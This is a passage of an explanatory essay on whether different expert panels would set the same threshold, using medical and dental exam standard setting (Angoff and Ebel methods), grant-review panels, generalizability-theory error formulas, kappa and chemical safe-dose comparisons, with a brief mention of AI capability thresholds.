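# Would a different expert panel set the same hazard threshold?

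## What does it mean to ask whether another panel would draw the same line?

A threshold is a point on a scale of dose, score or capability at which the required response changes. For example, a regulator may act when daily intake of a chemical in drinking water exceeds a set amount, and an examining board may license only candidates with at least 60 right answers. Measurement alone seldom settles where a threshold should lie, so institutions convene a panel of experts to recommend one. They usually convene only one panel. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014) point out in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results* that convening several panels is expensive, and that an institution relying on one assumes, with little evidence, that others would have recommended about the same threshold.

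Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025), in *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, tested whether two panels at a Malaysian dental school would set the same pass mark. They split twelve specialists who taught final-year students into two panels of six, matched for experience, rank, gender, ethnicity and field. Both panels assessed the same 20 multiple-choice questions using a version of the Angoff method. Each judge estimates the chance that a borderline candidate, imagined as someone who only just deserves to pass, would answer each question correctly. The average of these estimates becomes the cut score, the score needed to pass. One panel's cut score was 49.3 per cent and the other's was 65.8 per cent, so a candidate would need 10 right answers to pass under the first panel's standard and 14 under the second's.

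Both panels would fail a student with 9 right answers and pass one with 14. The choice of panel matters only for students who score from 10 to 13. Those scores form the disputed range, the values between the two panels' thresholds. How much a disputed range matters in practice depends on how many cases fall inside it. The school gave this paper to 38 students in 2022. If all of them had scored 15 or more, the two panels would have passed the same students.

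A gap like the Malaysian one can occur, but it is probably not typical. Ho and colleagues list several earlier studies in which separate panels reached similar results, and their own study used a short test and a small number of judges who were new to the method.

### Agreement inside one room

Inter-panel reliability is how closely the thresholds set by separate, comparable panels agree. It differs from inter-rater agreement, which is how closely the members of one panel agree with one another. An institution with one panel can observe only inter-rater agreement, and institutions tend to check that. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996), a teaching text for examiners, describes the common checks, which are to correlate the judges' ratings, compare the ratings with candidates' real results, or see whether the spread of ratings narrows from one round to the next.

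Both Malaysian panels would have done well on such a check. Their intraclass correlations, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, were 0.87 and 0.80 for the multiple-choice paper, which convention rates as good. The same judges also set cut scores for ten short-answer questions, and there the pattern turned round. Agreement inside one of the panels was poor, at 0.47, yet the two cut scores were 52.0 and 56.7, too close for a statistical test on twelve judges to tell apart. (That is weak evidence that the panels agreed, since so small a test would miss a real difference of a few points.)

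Unanimity within one panel is weak evidence that another panel would agree, because the members of a panel share a briefing, a moderator, a discussion, and whoever chose them. Anything that pushes all their estimates in the same direction won't show up in the spread between them. Six people who read the same clock will agree about the time even if the clock is fast. The panel effect is the part of the variation that members of one panel share and that only a second panel can reveal. Clauser and colleagues conclude that the spread within a single panel is best taken as a lower bound on the variation to expect when someone repeats the exercise.

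In the Malaysian case, the briefing cannot explain the gap, because all twelve judges trained together before splitting into two panels. The panels had different moderators, a doctoral researcher who lectured at the school and a psychometrician (a specialist in test measurement), though both followed the same written instructions. The panel with the higher cut score also had more teaching experience (a median of 21.5 years against 14) and included a surgeon, while the other had a radiologist. With only two panels, nobody can tell how much each of these differences contributed to the gap, or how much came from the panels' discussions.

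Research grant review provides better evidence on the effect of panel discussion. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) divided 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health among four constructed panels and assigned them applications from one pool of 25 real ones. The panels scored applications rather than setting a threshold, but they faced a closely related problem, because the agency's nine-point scale labels each point with a word such as "excellent" or "satisfactory" and leaves reviewers to decide what the word means. Average agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 after it, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. The evidence for this fall is weaker than for the rise within panels, because the between-panel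 figures rest on only 12 applications and the change narrowly missed conventional significance (p = 0.051).

Two panels scored the same application differently, even though the three assigned reviewers in each began with an average score of 3, where 1 is best. In one panel, the reviewers had reached 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then remarked that reviewers had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very high score, and all three moved to 5, one after another. That panel's final score was 50 on a scale from 10 to 90, and the other panel's was 30.

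This kind of convergence can outlast the meeting. In the experiments reported in Muzafer Sherif's *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), people in a dark room judged how far a point of light moved. When they judged alone, they settled on very different distances, with medians from about a third of an inch to more than nine inches. In groups of two or three they converged, and people who had started in a group mostly kept to its figure when they later judged alone. An institution that polls its panel members separately after they meet may therefore get the group's answer from each of them.

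Institutions will seat different panels if they follow different advice on whom to invite, and Cizek reports that the advice conflicts. Some specialists want every population with a legitimate interest in the outcome to be represented, while others want only people with expertise in the subject. Even panels with similar members could reach different judgements. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors they linked to disagreement, including reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, had small effects. Their data concern individual reviewers, but suggest that matching panels on these characteristics would not make them interchangeable.

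### Three versions of the question

"Would another panel draw the same line?" can mean three things, depending on what the other panel receives.

In the strictest version of the question, the second panel receives the same evidence and instructions as the first, so any difference between their thresholds comes from the people and the meeting. The best evidence comes from examinations, because an examining board can give several panels the same questions and the same method for setting a pass mark. Some medical studies come close to this. Researchers have given separate panels the same summary of research and the same list of clinical cases, and asked them which patients a treatment suits. Those panels sort cases rather than name a number, so an observer has to infer the threshold from the cases on either side of it.

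A looser version of the question keeps the evidence fixed but lets each panel choose its method. In the Malaysian study, each panel also used the Ebel method, in which judges sort questions by difficulty and relevance and then decide what share of borderline candidates would succeed in each category. Under this method, one panel's pass mark fell from 49.3 to 47.4 per cent and the other's from 65.8 to 55.9. If the school had let each panel pick its own method, the gap between them could have been as small as 6.6 points or as large as 18.4, with the same judges and questions.

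Some methods also tend to produce higher or lower cut scores because of how they work. Under the Nedelsky method, judges strike out the wrong options that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong, then assume the candidate guesses at random among the rest. The probability of a correct answer is 1/2 with two options left and 1 with only one left, so judges cannot choose a value in between. Cizek reports a hypothesis that the method often yields lower cut scores than others because judges avoid assigning a probability of 1.

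Chemical regulation offers some evidence on this free-method version of the question. Two agencies setting a safe dose (the daily intake that experts judge to carry no appreciable risk over a lifetime) may have the same animal studies but start from different ones, or allow a different margin for what the studies leave unknown. Often, though, the agencies also differ in their evidence, their mandate or the level of protection they aim for. Comparing them then addresses the third version of the question, which is whether institutions with different jobs reach the same number. Their numbers may differ without any disagreement among experts.

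Almost all the evidence from AI falls under this last heading. Each developer writes its own capability thresholds, which describe dangerous AI capabilities that trigger safeguards, and an internal team then decides whether a model has reached one. The wording, the tests, the model and the team's employer all change at once from one company to the next. The thresholds are also mostly text, so a reader often can't subtract one from another and must first work out whether two descriptions refer to the same level of danger.

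### Designed replications and natural comparisons

In a designed replication, such as the Malaysian study, researchers give the same task to two or more panels and compare the results. In a natural comparison, researchers compare thresholds that different bodies set for their own purposes, usually with different methods and mandates. Most comparisons between chemical agencies and between AI developers are natural comparisons.

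Natural comparisons use thresholds that were actually applied, but much besides the choice of experts varies from one panel to another. One body may have worked ten years after the other, with studies that the earlier one never saw. It may have admitted unpublished data or counted a different kind of harm. Its governing law may require it to protect infants, or to weigh costs against benefits. The published figure may also differ from the one the experts chose because, as Cizek stresses, a panel only recommends a threshold, and the authority it advises can adjust or reject the recommendation.

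These differences mostly make experts look further apart than they are. Experts can also look closer together than they are, because public bodies read one another's reports. A committee that knows a neighbour's figure may drift towards it or adopt it, and two identical limits are then closer to one judgement than to two independent ones.

Designed replications remove most of this but are less realistic. The Malaysian judges worked on an exam paper that students had already sat, and were assured that nothing they did would affect their careers. The grant reviewers in the study by Pier and colleagues were not allocating money, although 78 per cent of those who answered a survey rated the meeting as very similar or identical to a real one. Researchers also tend to draw their panels from a narrow pool. All twelve Malaysian judges, for example, taught in one faculty. A second panel from another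 university, with a different idea of what a new dentist should know, might have differed more from the first, but the experiment could not show this.

### Reliability and validity

If two panels agree on a threshold, it is reliable in the sense that repeating the exercise gives the same result. It may still not be valid, meaning it may not separate the cases it is supposed to separate. Panels that learned from the same textbooks or rely on the same faulty study can independently make the same mistake. In Sherif's dark-room experiment, every group that agreed on how far the light moved was wrong, because the movement was an illusion.

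Research on group estimates gives little reason to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people who learn others' estimates shift towards the common values, and when the crowd starts out biased, they gather more tightly around the wrong answer. Discussion can also improve estimates. In an experiment in *Adolescents show collective intelligence*, the group's agreed estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's own first guess for 96 participants, but not for the other 51. When they gave individual estimates again after the discussion, 76 had improved and 71 had not, even though estimates within groups had become strongly correlated. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) describes the wider literature as conflicting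 on whether such influence helps or harms a crowd.

Those experiments all had a true value to compare with, which thresholds generally lack. According to Cizek, early specialists treated a cut score as an unknown quantity that judges were trying to estimate, but a growing number abandoned that view after a fierce debate in the late 1970s, in which one critic called the whole procedure arbitrary. A panel can still get facts wrong. A judge can misjudge how weak students will do on a question, which the examination results will show, and a toxicologist can misread a study. But even a panel that gets every such fact right still has to choose how much risk to accept.

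Two panels can have the same data, make no mistakes, and still set different cut scores because they weigh errors differently. Suppose a dental school knows what share of the students at each examination score are competent. One method in Cizek's text puts the cut score where that share reaches 50 per cent, which treats licensing an incompetent dentist and failing a competent one as equally bad. A panel that considers the wrongful licence four times as bad should set the cut score where the share reaches 80 per cent. Of five students at that score, four are competent and one is not, so passing all five produces one error with a weight of four, and failing all five produces four errors with a weight of one each. The harms are equal at 80 per cent, and below it passing the students does more harm than failing them.

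An outsider can't tell a gap of this sort from one caused by a misread study or a forceful chair. Some procedures make the choice explicit. Under the Hofstee method, which Cizek also describes, each judge states the lowest and highest cut score they could accept and, separately, the smallest and largest share of failures they could tolerate. If two panels differ on the tolerable share of failures, further study of the test questions will not resolve the disagreement, and the authority that commissioned them has to decide which share to accept.

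## How is disagreement between panels measured?

Robert Brennan, a measurement specialist at the University of Iowa, considers the key to judging a cut score to be how much it would vary if an institution repeated the whole process, from recruiting and briefing new judges to letting them discuss and taking their final figures. A panel that votes three times over two days still produces one result, because only the last vote counts. Ricker's review of the Angoff method, *Setting Cut-Scores* (2006), notes that the 1999 edition of the American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* tells examiners to report an estimate of this variation.

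The usual estimate comes from a single panel. Each judge's Angoff estimates add up to that judge's cut score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the judges' cut scores divided by the square root of the number of judges, and it measures how much the panel's average might vary by chance.

That division assumes that the judges are independent of one another. Ricker reports MacCann and Stanley's objection that judges stop being independent once they have discussed their first round. She adds that common training could create dependence even earlier, though telling judges to decide for themselves might reduce any dependence that discussion adds. She also notes that a procedure meant to raise agreement may push judges toward figures that no longer express what they themselves expect of a candidate.

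### Separating panels from judges

Generalizability theory offers a way to handle influences that judges share. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true value plus a single error term, as Brennan explains in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*. Generalizability theory splits that error by source. Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* traces the newer theory to classical test theory and the analysis of variance, a standard technique for dividing variation among its causes. Brennan and Lockwood (1980), in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*, used generalizability theory to estimate how much variation to expect in the cut scores from each method.

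For a cut score, the reasoning starts from an imagined supply of comparable panels. If an institution could convene all of them, their cut scores would have a long-run average. Each panel sits somewhat above or below that average, and P is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of these panel deviations. Within a panel, each judge sits above or below the panel's own level, and J is the variance of these judge deviations. So one judge's cut score is the sum of three parts:

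judge's cut score = long-run average + panel's deviation + judge's own deviation

When a panel averages the cut scores of m judges, their own deviations partly cancel, and J shrinks to J/m. The panel's deviation is the same for all m judges, so averaging leaves it untouched. Averaging the results of n separate panels then divides both parts by n:

error variance = P/n + J/(nm)

The square root of this is the full standard error. An analyst with one panel can estimate J from the spread of its judges but cannot estimate P.

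With several panels, the analyst can calculate the variance of their average cut scores. This variance includes both P and J/m, so subtracting J/m gives an estimate of P. Suppose three panels of ten judges set cut scores of 58, 62 and 66, and the judges within each panel have a standard deviation of 6. The variance of the three cut scores is 16. Differences among judges account for 36/10 = 3.6 of this, so the estimate of P is 12.4, which is a panel standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

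P depends on which panels count as comparable. It is probably larger for an examining board willing to recruit teachers from across the country than for one that would only invite teachers from its own schools. A study can estimate P only for the kind of panel it sampled.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an examination has 100 questions. The standard deviation is 3 points between panels and 6 points between judges within a panel, so the variances are P = 9 and J = 36.

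| Design | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One panel of ten, panel effect ignored | 36/10 = 3.6 | 1.9 |
| One panel of ten | 9 + 3.6 = 12.6 | 3.5 |
| One panel of twenty | 9 + 1.8 = 10.8 | 3.3 |
| Two panels of five | 4.5 + 3.6 = 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Two panels of ten | 4.5 + 1.8 = 6.3 | 2.5 |

A board with one panel of ten would report a standard error of 1.9 when the real figure is 3.5. The difference between two such panels' cut scores has twice the variance of either score, or 25.2, so its standard deviation is 5.0. If the deviations are normally distributed, the two cut scores will be within about 10 points of each other 95 per cent of the time. Using its own figure of 1.9, the board would have expected a gap of no more than about 5 points.

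Doubling the panel to twenty judges only reduces the standard error from 3.5 to 3.3, and no number of judges in one panel could bring it below 3. Splitting the original ten into two panels of five reduces it to 2.8 without recruiting anybody. The split helps only if the two panels are separate. A forceful moderator who ran both would push them the same way, and the true standard error would then be larger than the formula gives.

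Discussion can widen the gap between the reported error and the real one. Suppose it reduces the standard deviation between judges from 6 to 3, but each panel settles around its own figure and the standard deviation between panels rises to 4. The board's reported standard error then falls from 1.9 to 0.9, while the full standard error rises from 3.5 to 4.1.

### Adding the questions

The formula so far treats the questions as given, but an examination uses only some of the questions it might have used. If every judge rates the same k questions, and the cut score is expressed as an average per question, three more terms join the error variance:

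Q/k + S/(nk) + R/(nmk)

Q is the variance in estimates between questions. S is the variance from panels disagreeing about particular questions, as when one panel thinks a question on drug doses is easy and another thinks it is hard. R is the variance from individual judges disagreeing about particular questions, plus any other variance the analysis can't explain.

Whether Q belongs in the error depends on whether the institution wants to know how much the cut score would vary for the same paper or for a new one. Two panels that judge the same paper face the same questions, so Q cannot make their cut scores differ, although S and R can. If next year's panel judges a new paper, Q matters, but some of it is legitimate because a harder paper should have a lower cut score. *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Clauser, Kane and Clauser, 2019) treats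 variability between judges, and possibly between panels, as error in the cut score, and addresses the effect of questions separately.

The error in the cut score is also linked to the error in a candidate's mark through the exam questions. Brennan and Lockwood assumed that the two errors were unrelated, but Ricker reports that Kane and Wilson disputed this because both come from the same questions. If an exam has hard questions, candidates score lower, and judges who recognise the difficulty also set a lower cut score, so fewer candidates are misclassified. If the judges misread which questions are hard, the two errors can go in opposite directions and misclassify more people.

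### How many panels does it take?

Clauser and colleagues applied generalizability theory to six separate Angoff exercises, each with three panels. The panel effect made up a large part of the total error variance in four of the six, but was negligible in some cases. P in the formula cannot be negative, so the full error variance is at least J/m. This is why the researchers treat the variability in a single panel as a lower bound.

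Three panels are too few to estimate a variance reliably. With the invented figures above, where the true panel standard deviation is 3, about a quarter of three-panel exercises would by chance produce cut scores so close together that the estimate of P was zero or less. An exercise with no visible panel effect may therefore still have a real one. Chance can also inflate the estimate in any one exercise, but it is less likely to explain four large effects out of six than a single large effect.

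Most designed replications have only two panels, which is a weak basis for estimating how much panels disagree. Brennan (2002) proves in *Estimated Standard Error of a Mean When There are only two Observations* that the estimated standard error of the average of two results is half the difference between them. He first wrote the proof for a programme that set achievement levels in the 1990s, in which two groups of raters each judged half the questions. If two panels set cut scores of 60 and 66, their average is 63 and its estimated standard error is 3, so the range within one standard error of the average runs from one panel's cut score to the other's.

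Brennan calls the range between the two panels' results a 68 per cent confidence interval. That figure is too high, because the standard error is itself estimated from only two results. If the deviations are symmetrical, each panel's result is as likely to fall above the long-run average as below it. The range contains that average only when the two results fall on opposite sides of it, which happens 50 per cent of the time.

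A close match between two panels can be especially misleading. In the invented example, about one pair of panels in six would set cut scores within a point of each other. A board that saw such a pair would estimate the standard error of their average at half a point or less, when the true value is 2.5. In about four pairs out of ten, the estimate of P would be zero or negative. One two-panel study can reveal a large gap, as the Malaysian one did, but analysts need many pairs to show that the gap between panels is usually small.

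### What a simulation of panels leaves out

Researchers can also simulate panels on a computer, where they know the correct cut score because they chose it. In *Insights into the Angoff method*, Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) simulated 4,900 Angoff panels. They varied the numbers of judges and questions from 5 to 80 each, and ran each of the 49 combinations 100 times. Each simulated judge had a set level of accuracy, stringency and influence over the other judges. The researchers fixed the true cut score at zero and measured how far each panel's cut score was from it.

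In the simulation, adding judges noticeably improved precision up to a panel of about 30 on tests of ten or fewer questions. On longer tests, going beyond 15 to 20 judges improved it little. The researchers recommend about 15 judges for tests of 80 questions or more, and at least 20 for tests of fewer than 15 questions. A second round, which gave more weight to the more influential judges, made almost no difference. The average distance from the true cut score was 0.060 standardised units after the first round and 0.0613 after the second.

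In the simulation, agreement within a panel was a poor guide to its accuracy. The spread among a panel's judges explained only 5.1 per cent of the variance in how far its cut score fell from the true one. Shulruf and colleagues point out that a panel of uniformly harsh judges would look more precise, by the usual measure, than a panel of harsh and lenient judges whose cut score was closer to the true one.

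These results come from a model with no panel effect, so nothing pushed a whole panel in one direction the way a briefing or a chair's remark might. The program drew each judge's stringency separately, around an average of zero, so harsh and lenient judges tended to cancel out as the panel grew. The second round changed only the weight given to each judge's original figure, so no simulated judge ever gave up a figure for the group's. The finding that discussion makes little difference therefore applies to a very mild form of discussion.

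The advice on panel size accounts for the J/m part of the error and assumes that P is zero. In the worked example, the standard error would then be 1.5 for a panel of 15 and 0.7 for a panel of 80. With a panel standard deviation of 3, these rise to 3.4 and 3.1. The same limit applies to an older estimate by Jaeger, cited by Shulruf and colleagues, that at least 87 randomly chosen judges are needed to be 95 per cent sure of an error no larger than one question. If those judges all sat in a single panel, and panels varied as in the invented example, even an unlimited number of judges would come within one question of the long-run average only about a quarter of the time.

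### Intraclass correlation

Many studies report a coefficient of agreement without a standard error. One such coefficient, the intraclass correlation, is the share of total variance that comes from real differences between the things being judged rather than differences between the judges.

Suppose two panels estimate how many borderline candidates in a hundred would answer each of four questions correctly. The first panel's estimates are 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the second panel's are 60, 70, 80 and 90. The panels rank the questions identically, and the ordinary correlation between their estimates is 1, but their cut scores, which are the averages of their estimates, are 55 and 75 per cent.

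The consistency version of the intraclass correlation ignores the difference between the panels' averages, and here it also equals 1. The absolute-agreement version counts that difference as disagreement. The four questions have average estimates of 50, 60, 70 and 80, with a variance of 167, and the two panels' averages of 55 and 75 have a variance of 200. The intraclass correlation is then 167/(167 + 200), or 0.45. A reader who sees only "intraclass correlation" in a paper has to find out which version the researchers used before concluding anything about the cut score.

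Even the stricter version depends on the choice of questions. If the first panel had estimated 10, 30, 50 and 70 and the second 30, 50, 70 and 90, their cut scores would still be 20 points apart, but the coefficient would rise to 0.77 because the questions would differ more from one another, with a variance of 667. Adding very easy and very hard questions to a paper can therefore raise the reported agreement without bringing the two panels any closer. For a cut score, the gap in points is the more useful figure.

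Agreement between judges in one sitting can also differ from agreement between that sitting and a repeat. George, Haque and Oyebode (2006), in *Standard setting*, found an inter-rater reliability of 0.81 to 0.82 for a version of the Angoff method without group discussion. Test-retest reliability, which measures how well a second attempt reproduces the first, was 0.59 to 0.74. They caution that they had few judges, particularly for the repeat.

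### Kappa

Panels in medicine often sort cases into categories, such as patients who should and should not have an operation. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two panels put in the same category, but two panels that sorted at random would also agree on some of them. Kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, and divides the result by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

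kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose panels A and B consider the same 100 patients and each recommends surgery for 50. They agree on 80 patients. If each had picked its 50 at random, they would have agreed on about 50 patients, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60. The table compares this case with two other invented cases in which the panels also agree on 80 patients.

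| Case | Both operate | Only A operates | Only B operates | Neither operates | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each panel operates on 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.60 |
| A operates on 60, B on 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0.62 |
| Each panel operates on 90 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.11 |

If two panels each choose to operate on 90 of 100 patients and agree about 80 of the 100, kappa is slightly below zero, because panels choosing 90 at random would agree about 82 on average. A low kappa can therefore mean that nearly all the cases belonged in one category, so it is risky to compare kappas between studies with very different mixes of patients.

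The other two cases matter more for thresholds. Their kappas are almost the same, but the panels disagree in different ways. When each panel recommends surgery for 50 patients, they are equally willing to operate but disagree about which patients should have surgery. When A recommends it for 60 and B for 40, A accepts every patient that B accepts and 20 more. This pattern would appear if both panels ranked the patients identically and B set a higher threshold, and the 20 extra patients would then make up the disputed range. Distinguishing the two cases requires the counts behind the kappa, especially the number of disagreements in each direction.

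### Why chemical limits are compared as ratios

Subtraction gives a poor picture of how far apart safe doses of chemicals are, because they can differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more. Suppose three agencies set daily limits for one chemical of 1, 0.5 and 0.001 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The second agency allows half of what the first allows, and the third allows a thousandth. Subtracting the second and third limits from the first gives 0.5 and 0.999, which makes the third agency seem to disagree with the first only about twice as much as the second does.

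Analysts compare two limits by dividing one by the other, and often put the ratio on a logarithmic scale, where each unit stands for a factor of ten. A thousandfold gap is three units, and a twofold gap is about 0.3. The ratio is the same whether both limits are in micrograms or milligrams.

The logarithmic scale also suits how agencies set their limits. They start with a dose from a study, called the point of departure, and divide it by uncertainty factors, which allow for gaps in knowledge and for sensitive people. Suppose the first agency starts from 100 micrograms and divides by 100, which gives 1. The third starts from 10 and divides by 10,000, which gives 0.001. On the logarithmic scale, the tenfold difference in starting dose adds one unit to the gap and the hundredfold difference in uncertainty factors adds two, for a total of three. If the limits are simply subtracted, the separate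 effects don't add up to the whole gap. Changing only the starting dose would lower the first agency's limit by 0.9, changing only the factors would lower it by 0.99, and changing both would lower it by 0.999.

The variance formula also works on the logarithms of the limits. If the limits from comparable panels had a standard deviation of half a log10 unit, about 95 per cent of pairs would differ by less than 1.4 units, or a factor of about 24. Each agency usually publishes one limit without the figure each expert would have chosen, so an outsider can't split the variation into P and J.

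A ratio also doesn't show how many people have intakes between the two thresholds, so a twofold gap can affect more people than a thousandfold one.

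## How far apart do panels land when they judge the same examination?

Panels that judged the same questions have set cut scores from 0 to 25 percentage points apart. The largest gap was between the strictest and most lenient of 26 British medical schools, each of which followed its own procedure. The smallest was between the two panels at the Malaysian dental school, in one of four comparisons. Two schools picked at random from the British or Australian studies would typically differ by about five points.

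Most of these panels used a version of the Angoff method, which gives a whole panel several chances to drift in one direction.

### The steps of an Angoff session

A session starts with a description of the borderline candidate. The Malaysian judges described someone just good enough to practise safely and meet the aims of the course. In the Birmingham study *Standard setting*, George and colleagues told judges that a borderline candidate has an even chance of passing. That definition is circular, because the chance of passing depends on the cut score the judges are there to set.

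Judges given a short description have to fill in the rest themselves. Yeates, Cope and colleagues, in *Exploring differences in individual and group judgements in standard setting*, watched meetings at British medical schools and interviewed the judges, and found that they were imagining quite different people. Some pictured a student who had missed classes, others one who knew the facts but couldn't apply them, and others one who was good at taking tests. Averaging softens these differences if judges keep their pictures to themselves, but if the opening discussion gives them all the same picture of a fairly strong student, every later rating in the room will be high.

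In *Standard setting in Australian medical schools*, Ward, Chiavaroli and colleagues (2018) surveyed ten schools whose judges rated questions by the Angoff method or a related one. Only three of the schools held a session to agree on what a borderline candidate was like.

The judges then rate each question alone. Those who struggle to put a probability on one student can picture 100 borderline students and estimate how many would answer correctly, according to *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart, 2023). Judges tend to expect too much of students on hard questions and too little on easy ones. These errors partly cancel when a paper has both kinds of question, but on a hard paper they would raise the whole panel's cut score, and the judges would still agree with one another.

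The organisers' choices can also affect the cut score. Seven of the ten Australian schools gave judges the answers, which may make a question look easier than it is. Because a student guessing among five options is right 20 per cent of the time, some also barred ratings below that level, which can only raise the cut score.

After the first ratings, judges may receive two kinds of feedback. One shows how their colleagues rated each question. In Malaysia, judges received the mean, median and spread of the ratings and the cut scores these implied. The other is performance data, usually the percentage of real candidates who answered each question correctly. That percentage includes both strong and weak candidates, so judges still have to decide how much lower it would be for borderline candidates.

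Then the judges discuss the questions on which they differ and record their final ratings. Yeates and colleagues saw judges share useful information and argue over the details of clinical cases. They also saw a good deal of conformity, because groups tended to assume that a judge with an unusual rating was probably wrong. In research on the Angoff method generally, discussion has tended to raise both cut scores and agreement, while performance data have tended to lower cut scores.

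### The Malaysian panels in full

The Malaysian judges took all of these steps except reviewing performance data. In each room they rated the questions twice on their own, with feedback in between, and a third time after discussion. They first rated both papers by the Angoff method. For the short answers, they predicted how many of the available marks a borderline candidate would earn. They then judged the same questions by the Ebel method.

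For the Ebel method, judges sort the questions into a grid by difficulty and relevance. Ho and colleagues give the percentage of borderline candidates whom the judges expected to succeed in each category:

| Relevance | Easy | Moderate | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Important | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Additional | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The cut score is the average percentage across all the questions. A judge who rates ten questions as essential and easy, and ten as important and moderate, sets a cut score of 65 per cent. If the same judge decides that the first ten are important rather than essential, the cut score falls to 55 per cent, even though the judge still rates them as easy. The grid therefore mixes a prediction of what borderline candidates know with a view of what they ought to know.

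The next table gives the median of the six judges' final cut scores in each panel. The doctoral researcher moderated Panel A.

| Questions and method | Panel A | Panel B | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Angoff | 49.75 | 66.12 | 16.37 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Ebel | 48.13 | 55.50 | 7.37 | 0.004 |
| Short answer, Angoff | 51.75 | 58.00 | 6.25 | 0.092 |
| Short answer, Ebel | 49.50 | 49.50 | 0 | 0.936 |

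On the multiple-choice questions, the test statistic is as extreme as it can be with six judges on each panel, so every judge in panel B must have given a higher final figure than every judge in panel A, under both methods. But the judges on each panel had just been talking to one another, so their six figures are closer to one opinion than to six independent ones. The low p-value confirms that these two panels reached different results, but it gives little idea of how often two such panels would differ.

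Ho and colleagues describe the short-answer results as consistent across panels, which is too strong a conclusion from so few judges. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between the panels' average Angoff cut scores, based on the spread of the judges' figures, runs from about −1 to 10 points. The panels' Ebel medians were identical, but the true gap could still be as large as about six points in either direction. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if the judges were independent.

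Panels can also set the same cut score even when their members disagree about which questions are hard. When panel B sorted the short-answer questions by difficulty, its members' agreement (kappa) was 0.03, barely better than chance, while panel A's was 0.47. The two panels still arrived at the same median, because judges can rate individual questions differently and produce the same average.

The Ebel method halved the gap on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because of its grid. Ho and colleagues present a single set of category percentages as the judges' consensus, so both panels apparently used it. The panels could then differ only in how they sorted the questions into categories. No question could count for more than 80 per cent, which limited how high a demanding panel could set the pass mark.

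Ho and colleagues suggest that the panels differed more on multiple-choice questions because plausible wrong options make it hard to predict whether a weak student will answer correctly. They may be right, but other panels have agreed closely on multiple-choice papers. The difference in specialties (one panel had a radiologist, the other a surgeon) is not a convincing explanation either. Ho and colleagues cite several studies in which judges' specialties made little difference, including Norcini and colleagues' (1988) study of a critical-care examination.

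All four of panel A's medians lie within two points of 50 per cent, the faculty's usual fixed pass mark. Its judges may have concluded independently that 50 was about right, or they may have drifted towards the familiar figure. Ho and colleagues compare the panels' cut scores with each other and with this benchmark, but do not report how many of the 38 students would have failed under each.

### Panels that agreed

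Norcini and Shea (1992) found much closer agreement between panels. As Ho and colleagues describe the study, four independent panels set standards for two medical examinations, six months apart. The panels' average estimates for individual questions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97, and their cut scores were consistent.

These judges saw performance data, which probably explains some of the agreement. Two panels that see the same percentages will tend to rank the questions alike, even if they would have disagreed without them. In a 2009 experiment by Clauser and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues also summarise, judges' first estimates corresponded only weakly to the questions' real difficulty. The judges changed their estimates substantially after seeing performance data, even when the experimenters had falsified the data.

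In a follow-up to Norcini and Shea's study two years later, the judges worked without performance data. Their estimates for individual questions varied somewhat, but the average cut scores stayed close to the earlier ones, so shared data cannot fully explain the study's findings.

*Consistency of Angoff-Based Standard-Setting Judgments* (Tannenbaum and Kannan, 2015), the largest of these studies, examined nine American licensing tests for teachers, each with two independent panels of 14 to 23 judges. According to Ho and colleagues, the panels differed minimally, both on individual questions and on cut scores, and discussion did not affect how consistent they were. These nine pairs are evidence against treating a gap of 16 points as the normal result of asking a second panel.

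Panel size is the most obvious difference from the Malaysian case, but it does not explain the wide gap on the Malaysian multiple-choice paper by itself. The standard deviation between judges' final Angoff cut scores on that paper was only two or three points in each room. If chance variation among judges were the only source of error, two panels of six would rarely differ by more than about three points. Small panels may still have contributed, since one or two persuasive people have more influence in a group of six than in a group of twenty. The Malaysian judges were also new to standard setting and had a paper of only 20 questions. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause is not known.

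The Birmingham study cannot be counted as a third example of stability. George and colleagues convened a panel of seven judges to rate 50 questions, and six months later a panel of five. Three people sat on both panels, and the same senior examiner led both meetings. The first panel's cut score was 58.17 per cent. *Standard setting* gives no cut score for the second panel, only the agreement among its members and the correlations between the three returning judges' ratings at the two meetings. Those correlations would be the same if a judge had raised every rating by the same amount.

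All 78 students in Birmingham passed at the first panel's cut score. If a second panel had set any lower cut score, they would all still have passed.

### Judges divided at random

The Malaysian organisers matched their panels by hand. In *Standard setting anchor statements*, Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021) instead divided 15 medical teachers at random into panels of seven and eight, after balancing for discipline and experience of the Angoff method. Both panels rated the same two tests of 100 questions each.

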